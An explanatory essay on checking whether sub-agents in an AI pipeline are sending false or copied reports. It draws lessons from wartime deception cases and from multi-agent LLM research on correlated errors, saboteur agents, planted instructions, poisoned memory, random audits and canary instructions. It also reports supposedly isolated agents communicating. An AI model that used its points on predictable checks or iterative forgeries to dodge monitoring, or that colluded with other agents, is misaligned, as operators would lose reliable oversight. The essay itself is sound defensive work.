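Using a different model for each sub-agent does less to make their reports independent than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to err together, but so did the more accurate models from different companies.

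Separate instructions and workspaces don't guarantee that agents are independent either. In August 2026, the AI evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

Shared errors are a particular problem for majority voting, a common way of combining agents' answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative that looks at the agents' reasoning. Their system breaks each agent's reasoning into steps and merges the steps that agree into a tree, which branches wherever the agents diverge. At each split, an auditor model compares the next few steps on each branch and chooses the better supported branch. They also trained the auditor on examples in which the more popular branch was not always right, so that it would not simply follow the majority.

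The researchers tested the method with small models in four multi-agent systems and on four sets of questions. It was correct about 3.2 percentage points more often than majority voting. Asking a model to judge the answers without the tree did no better than voting. The difference was largest where at least one agent had found the right answer but the majority was wrong, so that voting always failed. The auditor recovered the right answer in 65% of these cases on school mathematics problems and 82% on a harder set of competition problems.

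This is good evidence for reading the reasoning behind the votes, but the auditor examines only the points where the agents disagree, so it can miss a spoofed report that they all accept. If three sub-agents start from the same forged log entry and then disagree about what to do, the auditor will compare their recommendations and never question the entry. An orchestrator therefore also has to check the evidence the sub-agents share.

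### Why two studies of faulty agents disagree

Computer scientists have long studied how a group can agree when some members send false messages. In the classic version of this problem, the group can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of language models could tolerate six faulty agents out of seven. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that such groups often failed to agree even with no faulty agents.

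The two teams gave their agents different tasks and measured different things.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions that have a right answer | Settle on a number when no number is better than another |
| Faulty agents | Weaker models | Models with instructions to prevent agreement |
| Success | The group's answer is correct | All honest agents hold the same permitted number before the deadline |
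| Main result | 70% to 90% correct in mathematics, with six of seven agents faulty | 41.6% success with no faulty agents |

If five agents in a group of seven had the right answer, the group would succeed by the first measure and fail by the second. An agent can also check another's answer to a mathematics question by working through it, but in the number game it has no evidence to check and can only guess which number the others will choose.

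The tolerance that Zheng and colleagues report is also weaker than it sounds. They counted six of the seven agents as faulty, and they selected ten questions per task that strong models usually got right and weak models often did not. If only the one strong agent had been right before discussion, 14% of the answers would have been correct. On the mathematics questions, 63% to 71% were already correct, so on average four or five of the seven agents were right from the start.

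In a test of how models handle safe and unsafe requests, only 23% to 34% of the first answers were right. The group's final answers were right on between one and nine of the ten questions, depending on which agents could talk to one another.

The researchers then weighted each agent's answer by its confidence. When they measured confidence from a model's internal activity, the group reached the right answer every time, even when six of the seven agents were wrong. This method requires access to every agent's internal activity and a detector trained on questions with known answers. When the agents stated their own confidence, the group got only 20% to 40% of the safety questions right. This is the version whose accuracy fell sharply when Lee and colleagues added an agent that lied about its confidence.

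In the number game, Berdoz and colleagues gave each honest agent a random starting number from 0 to 50, and the agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of those numbers. In 600 games without saboteurs, the larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded more often than groups of 16. Adding even one saboteur to eight honest agents sharply reduced success, but the groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a number the saboteur had introduced.

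A warning in the instructions that there might be malicious agents also lowered the larger model's success rate when there were none, from 75.4% to 59.1%.

An orchestrator can decide alone, so it doesn't need its sub-agents to agree, and deadlock is less of a danger than in the number game. But unlike an agent given a mathematics problem, it often can't work out the answer itself. Neither study supports trusting a majority of sub-agents that may all have read the same poisoned file.

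### Finding copies through shared mistakes

Agreement on correct details is weak evidence of copying, because honest sources would agree on them anyway, but a shared mistake is much stronger evidence. Scholars use shared mistakes to work out which medieval manuscripts descend from which, and teachers use them to catch students who copy.

Suppose two sub-agents each get one figure in ten wrong, and a wrong figure is equally likely to take any of 20 values. If they work separately, they will give the same wrong figure in about one entry in 2,000 (0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 20). If one copies the other, they will do so in one entry in ten, which is 200 times as often. Copying makes a shared correct figure only 1.1 times as likely, raising it from 81% of entries to 90%.

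Language models weaken this test because their mistakes are less varied. If two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong figure 60% of the time, a shared mistake is only about 17 times as likely with copying as without it. A shared mistake could also mean that both models read the same bad source, but in either case their reports should not count as two sources.

The orchestrator has to recognise a mistake before it can use it. The German analysts could have spotted the invented corps in their agents' reports only if they already knew the real Allied order of battle. Mistakes in small details that are easy to check are more useful, such as a misspelled file name, a time in the wrong time zone or, in the Niger documents, a minister who had left office.

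A careful deceiver will vary the details of its false reports, as MI5 did when it made sure that its agents didn't agree too closely, so the absence of shared mistakes is weak evidence that sources are separate. A record of which files each sub-agent opened is more dependable if the harness writes it, rather than the sub-agent. The orchestrator can then group the reports by origin. If all three recommendations to restore trace back to one log, the next sub-agent should examine the database files.

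## Contradictions, silences and missing evidence

Before consulting another source, an orchestrator can check whether a report contradicts itself or other known facts, and whether anything is missing that should be visible if the report were true.

Suppose the database sub-agent writes that records began to go bad at 1:30 a.m., but cites a log that starts at 1:45. The report contradicts itself. If a backup job read every record at 2:00 without an error, the report also conflicts with an outside fact. And if the database raises an alarm whenever it finds a damaged record, a true report would mean there should be an alarm from that night.

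### Why a coherent report proves little

Deceivers try to keep their stories straight, so coherence is weak evidence that a report is true. Suppose 90% of true reports contain no contradiction, compared with 80% of false ones. Finding no contradiction then multiplies the odds that a report is true by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A contradiction is more informative, since it doubles the odds that the report is false. But a deceiver who checks his work might avoid contradictions 99% of the time, and a flawless report would then be slight evidence of deception. Similarly, the Dutch radio traffic looked suspicious because it contained too few coding mistakes.

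A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not what. In June 1943 British aircraft photographed large rockets at Peenemünde, on Germany's Baltic coast. German propaganda about a coming super-weapon had already alarmed the British, according to *Miracle Weapons*, from German History in Documents and Images. Intelligence officers put the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told a meeting on 29 June that an 80-ton rocket was absurd and that the Germans had built a sham to mislead the British. He was right to doubt the weight, since the V-2 weighed just under 13 tons, but the rocket was real and the error was in the British estimate.

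When two sources contradict each other, there is reason to doubt both, though it is tempting to pick one and forget the other. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a disagreement lowers each one's chance of being right to about 44% and leaves an 11% chance that both are wrong. According to Heuer, people seldom keep such doubts in mind. They decide that a source is reliable or unreliable, then treat its information as certain or ignore it.

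### A matrix for the failing server

Heuer later turned his advice to list rival explanations, including deception, into an eight-step method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he published in 1999.

The analyst first lists the possible explanations. In the server example, the database may be damaged, or the 2:10 software change may have caused the failure and the sub-agent misread the log. An intruder may also have spoofed the report by planting false entries in the log. The analyst then lists the evidence, including anything expected but absent, and marks in a matrix how each item bears on each explanation.

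| Evidence | Database damaged | Software change, log misread | False entries planted in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent recommends a restore | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The report contains no contradictions | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The log shows errors from 1:30 | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| A backup job read every record at 2:00 without an error | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| The database raised no alarm | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |

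The fourth step is to refine the matrix. The analyst removes the first two rows because they fit every explanation and so don't help him choose between them. He also looks for explanations he has missed, which people do poorly, according to research Heuer cites. For instance, a slow disk could have produced errors from 1:30 without damaging any records, and it would fit all five rows.

In the fifth step, the analyst ranks the explanations by how much evidence conflicts with them. An explanation that fits many items of evidence may still be wrong, since the same items may fit its rivals. Damage to the database now looks doubtful because two items conflict with it. In the sixth step, the analyst asks which items this conclusion depends on. If the backup job had skipped the live records that night and the alarm had been switched off, both conflicts would disappear.

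The analyst then reports how likely each explanation is, including the ones he doubts, and lists observations that could change the ranking. Measuring the disk's response times would test the slow-disk explanation. Comparing the log with a protected copy on another machine would test for planted entries, because the copy would lack the 1:30 errors if an intruder had changed only the original.

That last test matters because the spoofing column contains no conflicts. Heuer warns that analysts can make almost any evidence fit a theory of deception, citing the CIA's long struggle to decide whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine. "Someone is deceiving us" is nearly impossible to refute, whereas a specific claim such as "someone added entries to this file after 2:00" can be tested and found false.

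Counting conflicts also leaves out base rates. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 server failures produced 260 recommendations to restore, of which 180 were wrong. Suppose ten of those 180 were spoofed. Spoofing would fully explain those ten, but the chance that any given recommendation was spoofed would be only about 4% before the orchestrator checked other evidence.

Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser, of the American research organisation MITRE, adapted the method to detect deception and applied it to the 1942 Battle of Midway. They expressed the explanations as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, which helps an analyst find the assumptions that matter most and the observations that would test them. The Midway example shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence that the method would have succeeded at the time, because Stech and Elsaesser knew how the battle had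 ended.

### Trials of the method

Experiments have not shown that the analysis of competing hypotheses improves judgement. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a known probabilistic answer. The analysts trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error.

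*The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (Whitesmith, 2019) found that ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which information arrives. In *Coherence of Probability Judgments from Uncertain Evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people six cases with sources of varying reliability. Those who used ACH were no better at giving consistent probabilities, such as making those of two alternatives add up to 100%.

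A different procedure did help. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly, then averaged them across analysts. The average error fell by 61%.

These trials were with people, and software can make a model complete every step. But the model still has to decide what fits and what conflicts, and a matrix full of wrong entries will look as thorough as a correct one. An orchestrator has better reason to use the matrix to find neglected explanations and choose the next check than to treat the column totals as probabilities.

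### Contradictions between agents

Agents' answers can show where to look for a false report, but tracing it usually requires other records too. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against planted instructions and false information that spread between agents. A small scoring model first reads only the agents' answers and flags suspicious ones. A second model then examines the fuller record behind each flagged answer, including the messages the agent received, the contents of its memory and the results its tools returned, and traces the contamination from agent to agent. The system finds where it began, corrects it there and reruns the later steps.

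In tests on agents that passed work along a chain, attacks succeeded between 24.7% and 52.0% of the time without a defence, depending on the kind of attack. With PropGuard, they succeeded between 6.3% and 16.0% of the time.

One of the rival defences, Challenger, has agents question one another's answers, with mixed results. On mathematics questions in the chain, it raised the success rate of planted instructions from 24.7% to 41.0%, possibly because a misled agent can challenge a correct answer as easily as a sound agent can challenge a false one.

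PropGuard looks for harmful influence in general, so these results don't measure how well a model spots contradictions. The researchers trained it on simulated attacks whose paths they knew, so attacks unlike those might be harder to trace. It also needs a full record of what each agent read.

Rerunning the later steps avoids a problem that Heuer describes in people. In one experiment, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after the experimenters explained this, participants still believed they were good or bad at the task. An intelligence officer who learns that the enemy controls one of his agents may likewise keep the impressions he formed from that agent's reports. If an orchestrator based an early plan on a false log, adding a note that retracts the log may not change the plan.

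### Noticing what is missing

Missing evidence is harder to notice than a contradiction, because nothing on the page draws attention to it. Heuer describes an experiment with fault trees, which are diagrams of everything that could go wrong with a system. One group received a complete tree and another a tree with parts left out. Even people who knew the subject failed to notice omissions that should have been easy to spot, and their judgements suffered.

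Heuer advises analysts to ask what they would expect to see if the enemy had a particular plan, how likely they would be to see it, and what they should infer if they don't. Analysts who skip the second question may be reassured by a lack of reports from a sensor that was idle.

### Israel's "special means" in 1973

Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence had listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means of collection". Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* quotes the writer Howard Blum, who describes battery-powered devices on telephone and cable lines buried in the sand outside Cairo. Operators in Israel could switch them on remotely and hear calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Changing the batteries would have required a dangerous commando mission, and the Egyptians might discover the devices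 or use them to feed Israel false information.

Israeli leaders called the devices an "insurance policy" and expected at least 48 hours' warning of a war. Their confidence grew in May 1973, when the devices indicated that an Egyptian manoeuvre was only an exercise. But according to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a reposted newspaper column, President Sadat had intended to attack that month and postponed it at Syria's request. The May episode was therefore a poor test of whether the devices could reveal a real plan.

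That summer the Egyptians found some other Israeli equipment, and from June Israeli military intelligence used the special means only for occasional tests. On 1 October Egypt began another exercise, this time to hide preparations for an attack. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports what Menachem Digli, who ran the collection department, told the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry. Digli said that two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday he had asked Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, to turn on the special means, and Zeira had refused.

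On the morning of Friday 5 October, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Zeira whether he had heard anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," Zeira replied. Dayan told the commission he had been certain the devices were on, and that this was a large part of why he thought Egypt could not prepare a war without Israel knowing. David Elazar, the chief of staff, reportedly asked twice that week whether Zeira was using all his sources, and Zeira said yes. Elazar took the lack of warning from the devices to mean all was well.

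Egypt and Syria attacked the next day. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* puts the Israeli dead at 2,656. In April 1974 the commission called for Elazar and Zeira to be dismissed.

Bar-Joseph's *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) treats the leaders' mistake about the devices as the missing explanation for why Israel had so much information but did not mobilise the reserves in time. Bar-Joseph believes that Zeira knew his superiors were mistaken and deliberately did not correct them. Zeira told the commission that he had not been referring to the devices when he answered Dayan, and that he did not usually pass decisions within his own authority to his superiors.

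Participants and historians still disagree about whether the devices were on. Yossi Langotsky, whose unit operated them, says Zeira allowed only a technical check on Thursday night, due to end by 6 a.m. on Friday, at least three hours before Dayan's question. Zeira said in 2013 that he had a document from the operator showing that the devices ran until 11 a.m. and picked up nothing significant. The historian Yigal Kipnis supports him, citing a telegram that listed the lines and a few minor findings. Digli, however, testified that Zeira gave permission for full use only on Friday night.

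It is also unclear what the devices would have picked up. Kipnis argues that the Egyptians knew Israel was listening and sent the final order to attack on paper. Noam Shapira, who handled signals intelligence on Egypt, thinks the devices would not have changed anything important. Uri Naaman, then a junior intelligence officer, remembers that the devices confirmed Egyptian preparations for war when they finally came on, but Zeira testified that they gave no indication until the war began.

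In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz agrees that Zeira misled his superiors but doubts that he misled Dayan. He argues that Dayan had political reasons for wanting Egypt and Syria to strike first and didn't need to know the exact hour. If so, Dayan's testimony was false. But the case against relying on the silence doesn't depend on this dispute, since Elazar and the minister Israel Galili also testified that they had believed the devices were on.

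Zeira's rule for using the devices was flawed, because a check that an officer uses only when he has doubts can't correct him when he is confident and wrong. He called such sources his insurance in case his analysts were wrong, but said he would switch the devices on only in a situation of uncertainty. For most of that week he felt certain that Egypt was holding an exercise.

### When silence counts as evidence

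How much silence reveals depends on whether the sensor was working (with probability w) and on whether a working sensor would have detected the event (with probability d). If the sensor rarely gives false alarms, the likelihood ratio of silence is

ratio = 1 − wd

The table starts from a 20% chance of attack and shows that chance after the sensor has stayed silent. The numbers are illustrative.

| Chance the sensor is on (w) | Chance it would detect an attack (d) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack after silence |
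|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.2 | 5% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.6 | 13% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.9 | 18% |
| 0% | 80% | 1 | 20% |

Israel's leaders reasoned as if they were in the top row. If Langotsky is right, they were in the bottom row for most of the week, and the silence should not have reassured them at all. If Zeira and Kipnis are right, they were closer to the third row, because the devices were on for one night but may have had little chance of picking up the plan.

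Silence should therefore count as evidence that nothing happened only to the extent that the receiver knows the sensor was on and would have reacted. A sensor can regularly signal that it is on, which helps the receiver tell a broken sensor from a quiet night and makes sabotage easier to notice. If an attacker can switch off the database's alarm system, silence may be more likely during an attack than at other times, and the matrix would then wrongly treat the missing alarm as evidence against an attack.

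### What Jones inferred from missing rockets

R. V. Jones relied on missing evidence of this kind in his comments on the Peenemünde rockets in an intelligence report of 26 June 1943. At least three reconnaissance flights had shown exactly one rocket in the open, and another had perhaps shown two. If the Germans had a large stock and were leaving rockets outside because their stores were full, the stock would have had to exceed the storage space by exactly one each time. Jones thought that would be an extraordinary coincidence, so he concluded that Peenemünde probably had fewer than twenty rockets, and that Germany as a whole had few.

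The photographs could support this because each flight had photographed a rocket. A camera that could show one rocket in the open could also have shown ten. It couldn't show rockets under a roof, so Jones also needed the argument about storage. He also saw no reason to assume the Germans had a rival establishment elsewhere, provided they were satisfied with Peenemünde's security.

Numbering log entries can make a missing one easier to spot. If the database numbers its entries in order, an intruder who deletes one leaves a gap, and an intruder who adds one has to reuse a number or renumber every later entry. The orchestrator can check the sequence without knowing what the missing entry contained. An intruder with enough access could rewrite the whole file, so a complete sequence is weaker evidence of an intact log than a broken sequence is of tampering.

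Opponents can also fake an absence. After British bombers hit Peenemünde in August 1943, the Germans dug dummy craters and painted roofs to look burnt, hoping that the British would see a ruined site on reconnaissance flights and not bomb it again.

### Making omissions visible in agents' reports

When a sub-agent reports "No errors found", it may have searched the whole log and found nothing, or it may have opened an empty file, lacked permission to read the right one, or run a search that failed. An orchestrator that treats the report as good news in every case repeats Dayan's mistake.

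An orchestrator can find out which of these happened by requiring the same fields in every report: what the sub-agent examined and for what period, what it tried, what failed, and what it didn't check. Suppose the database sub-agent couldn't open the live database files and based its recommendation on the log alone. In a free-form summary, it could omit this without the orchestrator noticing anything odd. If the report has a field for failed steps, the sub-agent has to name the files, leave the field blank or write "none". Software can automatically reject a report with a blank field. "None" is a specific false statement that the orchestrator can check against the harness's record of commands and error messages.

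As with the record of opened files, the harness should fill in whatever it can, including which commands returned errors. The sub-agent then only has to explain what a failure means for its conclusion. The orchestrator also needs separate values for "checked and found nothing" and "not checked", and should pass both on unchanged. If Dayan had received a list of the hours when each listening device was on, he would not have had to interpret "totally quiet".

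Required fields may achieve little if sub-agents learn to fill them with stock phrases. The fields also cover only the omissions the designer thought of, much as the people with the incomplete fault tree considered only the faults it listed. An operator can look for further gaps by comparing past reports with the harness's records, and can add a field when the same kind of omission recurs.

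## Tests and independent observation

An orchestrator that still doubts a report can question the sub-agent that sent it, plant a fact and watch where it turns up, or check the database through a channel the sub-agent doesn't control.

In the server example, questioning means asking the database sub-agent which records are corrupt and how it knows. An operator could plant a fact by adding a dummy customer with an unusual name to the live database, then asking the sub-agent for the newest customer record. Only a sub-agent that opened the live files, rather than just the log, can give the name. The harness could provide an independent observation by running the database's own integrity check and sending the output straight to the orchestrator.

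Questioning is usually the weakest of these tests, because whoever produced the false report can also produce the answers.

### Questions to a captured radio

The CIA's *A Small South Pole* reconstructs one such failure from official records. On 1 July 1943 an American submarine landed a four-man team, code-named Lagarto, in the Japanese-occupied Portuguese colony of eastern Timor. The team worked for the Services Reconnaissance Department (SRD), an Australian special operations organisation based in Melbourne. Lieutenant Pires, a Portuguese pilot, led the team, and Patricio Luz, a civilian, operated the radio. An Australian signaller, Sergeant A. J. Ellwood, joined them about a month later with his own ciphers. SRD told Pires to clear every message with Ellwood, but Pires resented a sergeant's authority and ignored the order.

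The local people were hostile, and the party kept having to move. By late September it had lost its rations and spare ammunition. Pires asked for an evacuation too late. On 29 September villagers surrounded the party and held it until the Japanese arrived. Luz escaped and stayed free for the rest of the war. Ellwood had no dry matches to burn his ciphers, so he buried them in the sand.

On 6 October the Japanese used Pires's emergency cipher to tell Melbourne that Luz had run away. They had also found Ellwood's papers, and that day they beat him until he agreed to transmit. He was so weak that a Japanese operator had to guide his hand to the key. His message gave a plausible position and said the party had not eaten for three days. Melbourne arranged a food drop. It also asked whether Luz had disappeared and who was operating the radio. Ellwood replied the next day that Luz had run away and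 that he was operating for Pires, who had lost his cipher book.

It was true that Luz had run away and that Ellwood was at the key, but a free party that had lost its operator would have sent the same answers, so they gave Melbourne almost no help in telling whether the party had been captured. SRD never asked how Lagarto had escaped the crisis it reported just before the capture, which would have been a better question, though the Japanese could have invented an escape. According to later messages, the party was going back to an area where it had earlier reported that the people were most unfriendly.

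SRD dropped supplies to Lagarto for 22 months. At the drop zone the Japanese made Ellwood aim the signal lamp while they operated it from cover nearby.

SRD also relied on Lagarto when it sent in more teams. The first, Cobra, landed on 29 January 1944. The Japanese had brought Ellwood to the landing place. He tried to escape and warn the team, but his guard raised the alarm. The Japanese captured Cobra within an hour. When Melbourne asked Lagarto what had happened to Cobra, it disclosed the code word the team would use if it was in difficulty and the authenticator, a word that would show the team was free. Within days the Japanese were transmitting as Cobra too.

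The Naval Historical Society of Australia's *An Essay on the Royal Australian Navy's Involvement* (2019) adds that the captured Cobra team left out its authenticator and that SRD reminded it to include the word, the same mistake SOE made with Gilbert Norman. The essay gives no source for the reminder, but on either account SRD told the enemy how to pass SRD's own test. A third team, Adder, landed in August 1944, ten months after SRD had asked Lagarto where it should come ashore. The Japanese reached the team within hours, and all five men died.

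### What the Sunlag party saw

At the end of 1944, an SRD group in Darwin took over responsibility for the teams and received no hint that anything was wrong. Its files of early messages from both teams were incomplete, and Melbourne would not or could not supply copies.

The first firm evidence of the capture came from outside the two radio links. In April 1945 Allied intelligence learned from an intercept that the Japanese on Timor had a copy of a questionnaire the Allies had dropped to both teams in January and February. The CIA account mentions no earlier intercept that revealed the capture, and no one who knew of it sooner and failed to pass it on.

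The Allies had accidentally planted a fact. If the questionnaire had gone nowhere else on the island, the Japanese must have got it from one of the drops. That did not prove the teams were prisoners, since a patrol might have found a stray container. The Allies also could not tell which team had lost the questionnaire, because both had received the same one. They might have been able to tell if each team's version had been worded slightly differently.

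SRD now needed someone to observe Lagarto directly, so it changed its relief plan without telling Lagarto. On 29 June 1945, two days before a scheduled supply drop, the Sunlag party (Captain A. D. Stevenson, Sergeant R. G. Dawson and a Timorese guide, Celestino dos Anjos) parachuted in near the drop zone. Stevenson watched the drop from hiding and saw that Ellwood was under guard.

Stevenson's sighting of Ellwood settled a question that 21 months of messages had left open. The Japanese didn't know Stevenson was there, so they couldn't stage what he saw. They had staged a scene for Cobra, whose landing Lagarto knew about in advance. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, people posing as villagers had met that team on the beach. The scheduled drop also gave the Japanese a reason to bring Ellwood into the open at a time and place SRD could predict.

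But Sunlag's radio did not work properly, so the party could not report. Although SRD had heard nothing from Sunlag, on 2 July it sent in two more men, code-named Suncob, to find out what had happened to Cobra. The Japanese captured and tortured both. Sunlag spent five weeks evading pursuers before a launch picked it up on 5 August, and Dawson died of kidney failure a few days later. On 12 August the Japanese closed both radio links with messages thanking the Australians for their help "this long while".

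According to the CIA account, there is no evidence that the false reports did lasting harm. The losses came from the men, supplies and equipment that SRD sent in response to them. SRD's official historian later judged the operation grossly inefficient and criminally negligent.

SRD set up a good check but acted before it had the result. The same error can occur in an AI pipeline if a verifying agent crashes or runs out of time and the software moves on to the next step by default. If the restore depends on an integrity check, it should wait until the result arrives or a person explicitly decides to go ahead without it.

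### The water shortage at Midway

The Americans used the best-known planted fact of the war to identify a place name. According to the NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021), American codebreakers had solved enough of a Japanese naval code by the spring of 1942 to give Admiral Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, detailed intelligence about a major operation due in June. The intercepted messages called its objective "AF". Joseph Rochefort, who led the codebreakers at Pearl Harbor, and Edwin Layton, Nimitz's intelligence officer, thought this was Midway. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Battle Midway*, they had seen the Japanese use designators beginning with A for places in the Hawaiian Islands, and Midway was also the most probable next target. Some officers in Washington disagreed. Pruitt lists their alternatives, which ranged from Port Moresby, New Caledonia and Fiji to Hawaii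 and the American west coast.

In mid-May the base at Midway received orders to report, in an unencrypted message, that its water distillation plant had broken down. Parker, in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, describes the result as an urgent message to the naval district headquarters in Honolulu about a water shortage. The orders had to travel by a route the Japanese couldn't overhear. Pruitt says they went by submarine, while other accounts say they went by undersea cable. Two days later, by Pruitt's account, the Americans intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was running out of fresh water.

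Suppose Nimitz had thought it 70% likely that AF was Midway. Suppose also that the Japanese had a 50% chance of picking up the message and reporting it in a form the Americans could read, and that the chance of a report about water at AF was only 0.5% if AF was somewhere else. Such a report would then have a likelihood ratio of 100 and raise the probability to 99.6%. Without a report, the probability would have fallen only to about 54%, because the Japanese might have missed the message.

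The reply therefore showed, almost beyond doubt, that the Japanese used "AF" to mean Midway. It didn't show whether they would attack Midway, when, or with how many ships, which the Americans had to learn from other intercepts. The Japanese could also have used "AF" for Midway in messages about an invented operation, if they had known that the Americans were reading their code. But the officers in Washington disputed the operation's target, not its existence, so the test resolved their disagreement.

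The Midway ruse worked partly because the shortage was fictitious. A real shortage at another island might have produced the same Japanese report by coincidence, but the Japanese could hardly have learned of a made-up breakdown at Midway from any other source. Similarly, the dummy customer in the database needs an unusual name so that a sub-agent can't guess it or find it in another file.

### What a test gives away

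The Americans could have lost their best source by sending the Midway message. If a Japanese officer had wondered why a garrison would announce such a weakness in an uncoded message, he might have realised that someone was waiting to read his report of it, and the Japanese could then have changed their code.

Questions also reveal what the questioner wants to know. The questionnaire dropped on Timor would have shown the Japanese what the Allies did not know about the island. If an orchestrator asks a suspect sub-agent, "Why did the backup job find no errors at 2:00?", it reveals that it has the backup job's results, and a deceptive sub-agent can then prepare a story that accounts for them. The orchestrator would reveal less by asking the sub-agent to list every check it ran and the result of each.

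A planted fact can also mislead the side that planted it. Another agent might bill the dummy customer or count it in a sales report. The harness needs a private list of planted records so that it can remove them before anyone uses the data.

The deceiver can also learn from how the target reacts, as the British did from decoded German messages in 1944. The Japanese on Timor could tell that Melbourne still trusted Lagarto because the supplies kept arriving. When SRD grew suspicious, it kept the next drop on schedule and didn't mention its doubts over the radio, so the Japanese had no sign that anything had changed. An orchestrator can do the same by continuing to give a suspect sub-agent harmless work and keeping its doubts out of any file the sub-agent can read.

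### Attackers who can try again

The British got feedback slowly, and a bad mistake could have exposed an agent they had spent years building up. An attacker may be able to send an AI system one false report after another and see at once which ones it accepts.

Suppose a screening model stops 90% of spoofed reports. If an attacker can try 22 versions, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. In practice the attempts won't be independent. Small changes to a bad forgery may all fail for the same reason, but an attacker who sees why a version failed can improve the next one.

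An operator can make this harder by sending the same acknowledgement whether or not the system accepts a report, and by watching for runs of nearly identical messages. Neither measure helps much if the system uses a public model, because the attacker can test messages on his own copy, where the operator can't see him, and send only the version that works.

An attacker can't rehearse against a check that depends on facts outside the text. Better wording in a forged log entry won't change what an integrity check finds in the live database. The attacker would also have to alter the database or the program that checks it, and each needs a different kind of access.

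### Random checks

An orchestrator that can't verify every report can still check a random sample. If a fraction f of all reports is false, a check on one report picked at random misses a falsehood with probability 1 − f. After m perfect checks, the chance of having found at least one false report is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If 5% of reports are false, 20 checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one false report, and 59 checks have a 95% chance. Real checks are imperfect. If each check detects a false report only half the time, the chance that any one check finds a false report falls from 5% to 2.5%. Twenty checks then have about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and it takes 119 to reach 95%.

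The formula assumes that the deceiver cannot tell which reports will be checked. If the orchestrator checks every tenth report, a deceiver who notices the pattern can tell the truth in those and lie in the rest, and no number of checks on that schedule will catch him. The harness should choose the sample at random after the reports have arrived, so that a sub-agent cannot know which ones to write more carefully.

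Random checks also work badly against a deceiver who needs only one lie. If one report in 1,000 is false, 59 random checks have a 5.9% chance of including it, and the orchestrator would have to check 950 reports for a 95% chance. A deceiver who follows Axelrod's advice and saves his lie for the highest stakes will send a single false report among many true ones.

It makes more sense for the orchestrator to check every report that could lead to serious damage and sample the others at random. If only one report in a thousand recommends something destructive, checking every such report adds little work. But an attacker could predict this rule too, avoid the word "restore", and spread a false picture of the database over several routine reports, each too minor to trigger a check. Random sampling gives the orchestrator some chance of catching one of them.

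The prospect of a random check may also discourage people from lying, but it won't deter a sub-agent that is following an injected instruction without recognizing that it is doing anything wrong.

### Reruns, known-answer tasks and verifier agents

Running a sub-agent again on the same material helps catch errors that vary at random from run to run. If such errors lead it to wrongly recommend a restore 20% of the time, it will do so twice in a row only 4% of the time. But a false log entry will probably mislead it both times. A more informative rerun changes one thing, for example by replacing the suspect log with a protected copy from another machine. If the recommendation consistently differs between the two logs over several pairs of runs, the log is the likely cause.

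An operator can also slip in tasks with known answers, such as diagnosing an old server failure that engineers have fully explained. Airport security software similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. By the same sampling formula, a sub-agent with an error rate of 5% or more has less than a 5% chance of completing 59 such tasks without a mistake.

That result covers only the kind of task in the test. A competent sub-agent could pass all 59 and then obey an instruction hidden in the next real log, because none of the test logs contained one. The operator can add one to an old log, such as a harmless line telling any AI that reads it to use the word "heron" in its report. If the word appears, the sub-agent follows instructions in the material it reads. Like the planted fact at Midway, this line can provide evidence about control that a sub-agent's own message can't. If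 "heron" doesn't appear, the operator learns less, since a sub-agent may ignore a crude instruction and follow a clever one. The test also fails if the sub-agent can tell old cases from live ones.

A separate verifier agent is a more general check, but how well it works depends on the kind of attack. Yan and colleagues also compared PropGuard with Inspector, a rival defence that adds an agent to review the others' messages. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when agents passed their work along a chain.

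| Attack | No defence | Inspector | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, commonsense questions | 52.0% | 50.7% | 16.0% |
| Planted instructions, general knowledge | 40.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% |
| Planted instructions, mathematics | 24.7% | 39.7% | 8.0% |
| Attacks through tools | 44.0% | 18.3% | 6.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 29.3% | 31.3% | 6.7% |

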